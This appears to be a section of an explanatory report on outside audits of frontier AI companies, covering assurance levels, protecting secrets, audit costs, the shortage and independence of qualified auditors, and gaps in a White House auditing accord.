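The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. So for now, even a favourable audit would depend partly on the company's honesty.

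#### Secrecy

Auditors might leak a model's weights or details of a company's security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found that third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that companies vet auditors, make them read sensitive documents in a secure room and track which files they open.

Auditors also don't need to review every decision. Suppose a company made 200 decisions in a year to skip a test, and had no written reason for 10 of them. An auditor who examined 30 of the 200 at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10. This works only if the company gives the auditor a complete list of its decisions, which is another reason to require a record of each one.

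#### Cost

An outside review requires fees and staff time, and some of that burden is the same however small the company is. This could be a serious problem for a small developer, but it is a weak objection from companies with billions of dollars in revenue. They are probably shorter on staff time than money, because few employees understand the safeguards well enough to answer an auditor's questions. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company first review itself and fix what it finds, which would shorten the outside review.

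#### The shortage of qualified auditors

Few organisations have all the skills a compliance review requires. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly on compliance reviews and handling secrets but poorly on AI expertise. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier models, but they are small and hadn't conducted compliance reviews when the paper was written. The two kinds of organisation could work together, although each might then blame the other for a missed problem.

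Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to oversee them, like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a drop in quality, which will be difficult. If companies must hire auditors before there are enough good ones, they will hire whoever is available.

Auditors also have a strong reason not to upset any of the leading developers, because there are so few of them to work for. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

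The White House accord leaves most of this open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap still matters because a firm that had helped design a company's controls might also be able to audit them. The signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one on time and still have no findings a year later.
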